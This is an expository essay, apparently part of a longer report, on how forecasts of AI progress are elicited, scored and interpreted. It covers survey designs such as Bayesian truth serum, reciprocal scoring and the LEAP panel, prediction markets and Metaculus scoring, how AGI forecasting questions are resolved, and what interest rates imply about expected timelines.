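Here is one set of assumptions that produces these numbers. If the system passed, 40% of the panel would have heard a convincing hint that it had. If it failed, 10% would have heard a convincing but false hint that it had passed. Everyone on the panel knows both percentages and initially puts the chance that the system passed at 3 in 7. By Bayes' rule, someone who has heard a hint raises that chance to 75% and says yes, while someone who hasn't lowers it to 33% and says no.

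To predict the share of yes answers, each panelist averages the two possible shares, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Panelists who heard a hint expect 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%, and the others expect 20%.

| | If the system passed | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 25% | 21% |

Everyone's prediction lies between 10% and 40% because nobody is certain which case is real. The actual share who say yes is therefore above the average prediction if the system passed and below it if it failed. A majority says no in both cases, so a majority vote can't reveal a pass. The pollster doesn't need to know about the 40%, the 10% or the rumors.

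Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum uses the same comparison to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check the truth. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The answer earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is geometric, which gives 24.3% for "yes" and 74.7% for "no" if the system passed. A "yes" then scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.243) = 0.50 and a "no" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.747) = −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, much as the logarithmic score rewards accurate forecasts of events.

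Panelists don't know which case is real when they answer, so what matters is the information score they can expect.

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a hint | **0.19** | −0.13 |
| Heard nothing | −0.33 | **0.02** |

Panelists do best by answering honestly, whether or not they have heard a hint. Someone who has heard one takes it as a sign that others have too, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts. The argument holds only if the panel is large and its members start from the same beliefs and expect one another to be honest.

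Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, say that such methods can handle questions as open-ended as how likely humanity is to survive past 2100. They also show why honest probabilities may leave out much of what a group knows. Suppose there are three equally likely explanations, and the first is true. One expert has ruled out the second, and another has ruled out the third. Each of these experts honestly gives the first explanation a 50% chance, and everyone else gives it a one-in-three chance. Yet the two experts could prove it if they talked.

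Publishing these answers and polling again may not help. The group reaches 100% if everyone assumes that the two experts know different things, but stays at 50% if everyone assumes that they know the same thing. Uncertainty about the overlap can leave it at 69%. A similar problem could arise with AI timelines if one researcher knew that a hardware obstacle was gone and another knew that a software obstacle was gone. Osipov and Osipov therefore want experts to share their reasons in a chat alongside a play-money market.

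### Rewarding a match with other forecasters

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades, or ever. Two groups of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other group's median forecast, so researchers can score and pay them the same week. If one group's median is 12%, a forecaster in the other group who said 15% has a squared error of 0.0009, and one who said 40% has a squared error of 0.078.

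Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's answer could encourage accuracy as well as conformity. The argument is that if they can't talk to the other group and don't know which way it will err, their best guide to its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. They also have a reason to do research, because they expect the other group to do the same.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. Forecasters rewarded for matching another group's forecasts were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes under a proper scoring rule. They also used the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent. Nobody can fully check those estimates, because each country adopts only one set of policies.

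The accuracy result is a good sign for questions where skilled people can find the same evidence, but it can't show that the method works for HLMI in 2050. Forecasters have much less evidence to find on that question, and they may already know which way the other group leans.

### The 23% in the LEAP report

The Forecasting Research Institute faced a similar problem when it wanted to ask its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI progress in general. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks.

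People may well disagree at the end of 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported the last of these results as a probability, although the experts had predicted a share of votes. The November 2025 text said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

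The two can be very different. Here are four invented panelists who all give 23% as their answer.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Gus | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Hana | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| Ivan | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Farah thinks everyone will recognize rapid progress if it comes. Gus thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects some colleagues to see it anyway. Hana is sure that progress will be moderate and that nearly a quarter of the panel will exaggerate it. Ivan thinks rapid progress is fairly likely but expects half of the panel to deny it.

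If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* is the share who will choose "rapid" if it happens and *b* is the share who will choose it if it doesn't, then

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

To recover the probability, a reader would have to calculate (expected share − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*), but the institute didn't ask for *a* or *b*. The expected share equals the probability for someone like Farah, who trusts the panel completely, and can also equal it if the mistakes on each side cancel out.

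Yarrow (2025), a forum user, pointed out the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Yarrow compared the 23% with a forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. Yarrow also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 would say that a certain volcano had erupted. The share will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%, so it isn't obvious what someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should answer. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. It is 51% under squared error and 100% under absolute error, so panelists who didn't have the rule in mind could reasonably have chosen either.

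One of the report's authors replied that the method was deliberate, because using the panel's later judgment to settle the question let the institute reward accuracy. The author cited reciprocal scoring as related work. The author also said that most LEAP items are ordinary forecasting questions with clear outcomes, and that some people at the institute found the scenario questions much less convincing than the rest.

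The defense justifies asking the question but not reporting the answer as a probability. By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

New wording can't show what question the panelists thought they were answering. One forecaster admitted under Yarrow's post that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. That chance might be 40% for Ivan and is zero for Hana. If other panelists made the same mistake, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

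Yarrow also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that panelists had nothing slower to choose. The author answered that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If people can't agree on whether AI in 2025 had reached the slow scenario, they may also disagree in 2030 about which of the three scenarios happened, which would make the forecasts hard to score.

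The institute could have avoided most of this by asking each panelist for both a probability of rapid progress and a predicted share of votes. It could then have scored the predicted share in 2030 and reported the probability as an opinion.

### How well do researchers know their colleagues' views?

All these methods depend on people's ability to predict what others think. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system. Respondents gave their own forecasts and then guessed the median forecast of each group.

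As in AI Impacts' survey, some people gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. These are the median guesses:

| Who guessed | About whom | Chance by 2034: actual median | Guess | Year of 50% chance: actual median | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 25% | 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Researchers | Public | 30% | 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| Public | Researchers | 25% | 50% | 2050 | 2035 |
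| Public | Public | 30% | 40% | 2050 | 2050 |

When they had to guess probabilities, researchers thought that their colleagues were twice as confident as they really were. Their guess about their own profession was further off than their guess about the public. When they had to guess years, both groups got their own median exactly right and expected the other group to give an earlier date. (Dreksler and colleagues also report the mean guesses for the year, which are all later than 2050, probably because a few people named very distant years.)

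The correct guesses are limited evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, since many people would choose 2050 just because it is a round number. Some of those who guessed 50% may also have had no idea. The authors can't tell whether the pattern comes from the question format or from something specific to beliefs about AI experience. Even so, a survey that asked researchers only what their colleagues would say about 2034 would have reported 50%, when the actual median was 25%.

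Researchers gave lower probabilities than their colleagues expected, so low answers were surprisingly common, and the surprisingly popular rule suggests that the truth might be lower still. That inference would be reasonable if the low answers came from people with inside knowledge. But the researchers may have formed their picture of the profession from its most talkative members, in which case the gap between answers and expectations is not evidence about AI.

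Subjective experience is also harder to define than the ability to do a job, and researchers may discuss it less. They could be better at guessing one another's views on HLMI, but this result is not evidence that they are.

### When the crowd is wrong

The main objection to expectation questions is that they reward people for predicting a mistake that everyone else makes. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects the other group's median to be 15%. Under reciprocal scoring with squared error, she expects to lose 0.0625 by reporting 40% and nothing by reporting 15%. Even if she has noticed something that the others have missed, she has an incentive to leave it out of her answer.

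The objection is much weaker if she doesn't know which way the others will err. If she believes 40% and thinks their median is as likely to be 30% as 50%, her best report is still 40%. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when the groups can find the same evidence, have no contact with each other, and aren't known for forecasting too high or too low.

AI timelines meet these conditions poorly. Murphy and colleagues have published results in which superforecasters expect slightly less progress than experts, so anyone who has to match the superforecasters knows to predict slightly less progress than experts do. Two groups can also match each other by copying a well-known forecast, without doing any research.

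The surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared mistake if a minority knows better and knows that it is outnumbered. It fails if opinions have no connection to the truth. Suppose a fifth of researchers expect HLMI within five years because everyone at their companies talks that way, and researchers as a whole think only a tenth hold this view. "Within five years" would then be surprisingly popular even if HLMI were a century away.

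The timing of the other people's answers also matters. If panelists have to predict what colleagues think today, the best they can do is reproduce today's opinion, including its errors. LEAP's panel will vote at the end of 2030, when it can look back on five more years of AI progress. Someone who believes in 2025 that most experts are too cautious can therefore predict a large vote for "rapid", and the others' caution will hurt her score only if it lasts until the vote.

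Some errors may last that long, since people already disagree about what current systems can do. The panelists also both forecast and vote, so they could vote for the scenario they predicted, although one vote among more than 300 makes little difference. Even so, asking forecasters to predict a later verdict gives them a reason to think about what machines will be able to do.

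## Markets, scored polls and wagers

A panelist predicting how colleagues will vote has to consider their opinions as well as the progress of AI. In markets, scored polls and wagers, forecasters predict the event itself and gain or lose depending on what happens.

People with a stake in a forecast have a reason to research it. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that scoring rules can give people an incentive to acquire information they wouldn't otherwise have. Someone who spends a minute on a survey question has no such incentive, since an hour of reading wouldn't change what she receives.

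Betting also makes it expensive to give an answer for show. The head of an AI company might tell investors that human-level AI is two years away because this helps him raise money, and he can say the same in a survey for free. If he buys contracts at 60 cents that he privately thinks are worth 20, he expects to lose 40 cents on each. He may still accept that loss as an advertising expense if he is raising billions.

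A market also gives more weight to traders who bet more. A confident trader buys more than a doubtful one, and a trader with $10,000 can move the price further than one with $100. This weighting makes the forecast more accurate if confident and wealthy traders know more, as they may once bad forecasters have lost their money, but less accurate if the richest traders are merely overconfident.

Paying people to take a survey may persuade more of them to answer, but a careless answer earns as much as a careful one. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a research market on foreign events with about 300 users a month. It lists user payments of $3,000 a month but "No performance pay", so any reward for accuracy had to come from the game itself.

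### One trade in Hanson's market

An ordinary betting market needs at least two people who disagree and want to bet on the same question, and an obscure AI milestone may not attract them. A scoring rule works with a single forecaster, but when there are many, it leaves the organizer with many different answers. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules to avoid both problems.

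The current price is the last person's forecast. Anyone may replace it, and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, an automated market maker does this by selling Yes and No shares, which pay 1 if they turn out right. If traders hold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the cost function is

C = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

and the price of a Yes share is

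price = e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the increase in C that her purchase causes. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose a sponsor opens a market on whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028, with *b* = 100. Nobody holds any shares yet, so the price is 50%. Judith, an invented trader, thinks the probability is 70%. To move the price to 70%, she must buy *y* Yes shares such that e^(*y*/100) = 0.7 ÷ 0.3, which gives *y* = 84.7. C rises from 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 to 120.4, so she pays 51.1 dollars. She pays about 60 cents a share on average because the price rises from 50 to 70 cents as she buys.

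If AI reaches the milestone, her shares pay 84.7 and she gains 33.6. The logarithmic penalty for a forecast of 50% would have been 0.693, and for 70% it is 0.357. The improvement is 0.336, and multiplying it by *b* gives 33.6. If AI misses the milestone, the penalty goes from 0.693 to 1.204, and 100 times that difference is the 51.1 she loses. For any move from an old price to a new one, the gain if the event happens is

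gain = *b* × ln(new price ÷ old price)

Judith does best, on average, by moving the price to the probability she believes:

| Price she moves to | Shares | Cost | Gain if it happens | Average gain if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | **8.2** |
| 80% | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

If she dislikes risk, or doesn't have 51 to spend, she will stop before 70%.

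Karl trades next. He believes the probability is 60%, so he moves the price down to 60%. He loses 15.4 if the event happens and gains 28.8 if it doesn't. If it happens, the sponsor loses 33.6 − 15.4 = 18.2, the same amount one person would have earned by moving the price from 50% to 60%. However many people trade, the sponsor can't lose more than 69.3. With *b* = 1,000, the maximum loss would be 693, and Judith would need 511 to make the same move.

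The logarithmic rule could also be useful for timelines because it lets a trader bet that the milestone will arrive if governments keep their controls on chip exports, without changing the market's probability that they keep them. Hanson proves that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. Offering bets on every combination of events also does not raise the sponsor's maximum expected payment above that for the separate questions, although calculating all the prices can become very hard.

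### Order books, play money and medians

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another. If one trader offers 40 cents for Yes and another offers 60 cents for No, together they fund a contract that pays $1 to whoever is right. The order book is the list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. Matching traders this way requires willing traders but no sponsor to cover losses. If the highest offer to buy Yes is 20 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 45 cents, it's hard to tell what probability the prices imply.

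Li, Li and Cong (2026) draw on more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets in *Can LLMs Predict the Future*. They argue that settling bets in money requires precise criteria and filters out ambiguous questions. This filtering makes scoring easier, but it would also remove many of the questions people most want to ask about general AI. A payout shows that someone ruled on the question, but it is weaker evidence that the traders all read it the same way.

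Manifold gives new users 1,000 units of play money. Its traders risk their standing on the site and their enjoyment of the game, so they can bet on things that nobody would back with savings. Osipov and Osipov cite studies that found good calibration in both real-money and play-money markets, but they add that a well-calibrated price may not reflect everything the traders know.

Metaculus is a scored poll, not a market. Instead of a price, it publishes the median of its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones.

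The same beliefs can produce quite different forecasts depending on how they are combined. Suppose two forecasters give an event a 30% probability and a third gives it 70%. The median is 30%. In a market where each trader bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption in betting theory, the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth. That price is 43% if the three have equal wealth, but 62% if the third has eight times as much money as each of the others.

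Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records. For questions that resolved in 2021, this forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast, so the extra weighting made almost no difference.

### What a Metaculus forecaster can win

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main scores, both of which come from the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with 50%. For a yes-or-no question it works out as

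Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to the actual outcome))

On Metaculus, a forecast of 70% earns 48 points if the answer is yes and loses 74 if it is no. Judith would have made the same profit or loss in Hanson's market with *b* at about 144. But her profit depends on the previous trader's price, while Metaculus scores every forecast relative to 50%.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20% and the event happens, they get 83.7, 40.5 and −124.2. The scores always add up to zero, so a forecaster can gain only by beating others.

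In Hanson's market, a trader who agrees with the price earns nothing by repeating it. On Metaculus, copying the community forecast can earn a good score, because it is better than most of the individual forecasts behind it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that one of its writers, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying. Copiers who don't return to update their forecasts also make the community forecast slower to respond to news. Metaculus now hides the community forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

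Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. A guaranteed total of 10 counts as 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 counts as 200 on average, so a forecaster might prefer to gamble. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. AI questions may not be very independent, since one surprising year could settle many of them the same way.

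How Metaculus handles time matters more for long-term AI questions. It averages each score from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Without this rule, forecasters could improve their scores on a question such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030 by forecasting nearly 100% in the early years, when only a "yes" can end the question, and lowering their forecasts later.

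The rule keeps forecasts honest but leaves very little to win when a question resolves early. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024), about a set of visual puzzles, opened in July 2024 and was scheduled to close at the end of 2199. It resolved after five months, about 0.2% of its planned life. Scaled by that share, even the highest score Metaculus allows on such questions, 183, would have been about 0.4, and the community received 0.4. Only four people forecast on this question, but the same arithmetic applies to popular AI questions that close in 2200, so people who work hard on those probably do it for reasons other than points.

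### The equivalent bet

A bet can help someone put a number on a belief even without a market to trade in. Suppose an interviewer offers Lena two gambles. One pays $100 if a named panel rules that HLMI existed by the end of 2035. The other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls on the day of the ruling. She prefers the urn if it has 50 red balls and the HLMI bet if it has 20, so the interviewer tries numbers in between. She prefers the urn at 40 and the HLMI bet at 30, and at 35 she doesn't mind which she gets, so her probability is 35%.

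This works as a thought experiment, but the interviewer can also carry it out. After Lena names her number, he picks the number of red balls at random and gives her the urn if that number is higher than hers, or the HLMI bet if it is lower. If she believes 35% but says 20, she might get an urn with 25 red balls when she would have preferred the bet.

Risk aversion alone shouldn't change her answer, because both gambles pay $100 or nothing on the same day. But it does matter if the interviewer takes a common shortcut and replaces the urn with a certain sum. Suppose Lena values money at its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 to her and $25 is worth 5, and ignore her savings. The HLMI bet is then worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 to her, the same as a certain $12.25. Reading that as a 12% chance would understate her 35% probability because it ignores her risk aversion.

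Asking her to value the opposite bet as well would expose the error. She would value a bet paying $100 if HLMI does not arrive at $42.25. Her values for the two bets would then add up to $54.50, whereas those of someone indifferent to risk would add up to $100.

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which can bias the urn method. Lena might switch to the urn at 30 red balls even though she believes the event has a 35% chance. The method also requires money to be worth as much to her if the event happens as if it doesn't, a condition that Hanson states for scoring rules. HLMI could easily violate this condition by changing how much money is worth to her.

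### Writing a question that someone can settle

Whatever the stake, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. One question, opened in January 2020, appears in its original wording in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and has attracted about 1,700 forecasters.

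The question requires one system to pass four tests, all of which the text describes as easy for a typical college-educated human. Most of the clauses could block a capable system or let through a less capable one:

| Clause | Why a capable system might not count | Why a less capable system might |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Nobody runs the test, or the system admits to being a machine | The judges are poor at spotting machines |
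| Scores 90% on a robust test of working out what a pronoun refers to, such as Winogrande | Developers stop reporting results on an old test | Its training data included the answers |
| Reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | It picked up more than ten exams from the web, or nobody can count them | It trained on very similar problems, which the rules may allow |
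| Learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms with under 100 hours of play | Nobody bothers to try | It had already studied guides to the game |
| Is "unified", so that it can explain its SAT reasoning or describe its play | The developer uses separate models for games and language | The developer tuned one model for these four tasks and little else |

Later copies of the criteria leave out the limit of ten SAT exams, which makes the question easier to satisfy regardless of progress in AI.

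The Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which, causes the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes finals with four judges, four bots and four humans, and 25 minutes of questioning in each of four rounds. A bot had to fool half the judges to win a silver medal. The organizers last held the contest in 2019, in a format without judges. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the 2018 bronze medal, observed that a bot would give itself away by knowing the exact population of Norway. To pass, a system therefore has to hide some of what it can do. A trader in Manifold's *AGI When*, which also depends on a Turing test, sold his shares partly because he expected developers to keep their best models from passing as human. That could delay a result by years, however capable the models were.

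The words "of the type" help because they let the question resolve even if the prize doesn't exist. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself and resolved as Ambiguous, so nobody received a score. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026* closed with the community forecast at 60% and then awaited a ruling.

The weakly general AI question can resolve through a demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers". A company could resolve it with an announcement, without demonstrating the four results, or delay it by staying silent. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the date of the first public description of the system and its capabilities, so earlier private use wouldn't count.

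A forecast on this question therefore depends on what the forecaster expects developers and judges to do, as well as on her view of AI. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a system able to pass all the tests will exist by the end of 2028. If such a system exists, she gives a 50% chance that it will count by that date. If none exists, she gives a 5% chance that a false claim will succeed. Her forecast should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%, about half her probability for the capability itself.

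A question's resolution depends less on developers when a panel has more power to decide it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system* includes criteria that let a committee resolve the question even if nobody has demonstrated or claimed success. But traders then have to trust the committee. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* required agreement from "industry experts", and one user refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. Another trader bet 500 units on "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" clauses.

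## Why prices on distant AI events are hard to read

Two traders can agree on the chance that a contract will pay out and still want to pay very different prices for it. To read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance, we have to assume four things:

- The price matches the traders' average belief.
- The traders, taken together, know something about the event.
- A dollar at the end of the contract is worth as much to them as a dollar today.
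- A dollar is worth as much to them if the event happens as if it doesn't.

All four are reasonable for an election next month. None of them is safe for an AI milestone in the 2030s.

### From beliefs to a price

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) objected that economists were treating prices as probabilities without showing why the two should match. In his model, each trader is risk-neutral and spends a fixed budget entirely on Yes if she thinks the event's probability is above the price, or entirely on No if she thinks it is below.

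If each trader spends $100 when a Yes share costs 20 cents, a Yes buyer gets 500 shares and a No buyer gets 125. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so the market balances only when there are four No buyers for each Yes buyer. The price therefore shows that 20% of traders put the chance above 20%, but not how far above or below 20% each trader's estimate is. For a price π, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², which is 4% to 36% here. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal by the following June cost 75 cents, which in this model fits any average belief from 56% to 94%.

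Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked the worst case. His traders are reckless, since someone who thinks an event has a 21% chance stakes her whole budget at a price of 20 cents. Traders who instead maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth buy in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, so the market price is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

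These two invented markets show how much the assumption matters. All traders have equal budgets.

| | A fifth of traders believe | The rest believe | Average belief | Price with Manski's traders | Price with logarithmic traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 25% | 1% | 5.8% | 20 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Market B | 95% | 19% | 34.2% | 20 cents | 34.2 cents |

Real traders probably fit none of these cases. Wolfers and Zitzewitz modelled traders with several degrees of risk aversion, whose beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, and the price was usually within a point of the average belief. Very cautious traders pushed it towards 0 or 100, and bolder ones towards 50. They also compared betting prices on football games with the probabilities that about 1,300 people per game stated in a free contest. The prices were close to the average stated probability, though slightly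 more extreme.

That evidence settles the question for football, but beliefs about AI are much more spread out. The middle half of surveyed researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated a market with similarly scattered beliefs, American consumers' forecasts of the stock market, and found that the price depended heavily on how much traders disliked risk. They also warn that prices are least reliable near $0 and $1, or when something limits trading. A contract on AI in the 2030s could easily have all of these problems.

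The economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) gave a different answer to Manski. It defended the price as a good predictor, perhaps the best, without claiming that it was the average belief. This defense is fair where markets have a long record of predicting similar events. Nobody has such a record for distant AI milestones, so here the defense rests on how well traders have predicted other things.

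### Waiting for the money

At 5% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 61 cents now. A trader who gives an event a 60% chance should therefore pay at most 37 cents for a contract that pays out then. The 5% rate is realistic, since ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.92% on November 24, 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German financial site aktiencheck.de.

It is tempting to correct for this by dividing the price by 0.61. That doesn't work, because the delay also hurts the other side. If Yes costs 37 cents, No costs 63, and even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen should pay only 61 cents for No. She would do better with a government bond. Among people who plan to hold their shares to the end, trade makes sense only within a limited range of prices:

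| Years to wait | Value today of a certain dollar | Prices at which both sides could expect to gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 cents | 5 to 95 cents |
| 2 | 91 cents | 9 to 91 cents |
| 5 | 78 cents | 22 to 78 cents |
| 10 | 61 cents | 39 to 61 cents |

A few enthusiasts can keep the price of a one-year contract at 5 cents even if nearly everyone else puts the chance at zero, because betting against them earns less than a bond does. Low prices on distant events are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

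Paying interest on open positions can fix this. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward on positions in selected long-running markets. If a platform paid the full 5% on the value of the position, the trader who believes the event has a 60% chance could pay 60 cents. If it paid 4% and the price didn't change, she could pay up to 53 cents, which closes most of the gap. But the platform can change its rate, and she has to trust that it will still be in business in ten years.

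A trader could plan to sell before the contract resolves. The price she will pay then depends on what she thinks other traders will pay next year, and the contract starts to resemble an expectation question. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes scoring claims about 2050 against interim measures such as later market prices, and labelling those scores provisional because they are not facts about the world.

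### When the event changes what money is worth

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract itself. A football result meets this condition, but HLMI might not, because it could make everyone rich, put traders out of work or kill them.

Let *k* be the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with its value if it doesn't. A trader with belief *p* who buys at price π gains 1 − π, each dollar of which is worth *k*, or loses π. She is indifferent when *pk*(1 − π) = (1 − *p*)π, which gives

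π = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

| Belief | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

A price of 17 cents could come from traders who think the event has a 50% chance and expect money to matter little afterwards, or from traders who think it has a 9% chance and expect money to matter twice as much, and readers can't tell which from the price alone.

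Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, consider the extreme case in which *k* is zero, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they want. They show that if two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the worlds where money still has some value. The price someone will pay for an AI contract can therefore differ from the probability they give the event. Suppose Marta gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks it would cause extinction in half of those cases. She ignores the extinction worlds, in which she can't spend anything, and compares the remaining 20% with the 60% in which HLMI doesn't arrive. Setting aside the delay before payment, she will pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by 2035.

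Money could also be worth more if the event happens. A translator who expects AI to end her career would have less income in that world, so she might buy Yes as insurance, at a price above the probability she assigns to the event. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Someone who expects this would want money at that moment, which Yes would provide only if the contract paid out in time.

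Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. These prices are easier to read in one way, because *k* is probably close to 1. OpenAI could make the announcement in an otherwise ordinary year, without any change in what jobs and savings are worth. But the prices are weak evidence about whether AI can do everyone's job, because OpenAI may have commercial reasons to make the claim early or to avoid making it at all.

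### Reading beliefs from interest rates

If money loses its value in a world transformed by AI, people who expect that world should be reluctant to save for it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built an argument on this in early 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They measure the same change in the value of money that distorts the price of an AI contract.

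They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will die, *g* is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and rises. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

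People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Fear of extinction also pushes rates up. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out within a year, and expects the same income as now if it doesn't, should be happy to borrow at any rate below 100%.

Chow and colleagues then put AI timelines into a model. In the model, transformative AI has an 85% chance of bringing 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of causing extinction. If there is no chance of transformative AI, the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%.

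| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The rate on inflation-protected US bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without waiting for the AI to arrive. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund holding long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%.

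Rates have risen a good deal. The 30-year real rate averaged 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and *US-Anleihen* gives 3.19% for November 23. Taken at face value, a rise of 1.6 points since 2022 would correspond in the model to a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

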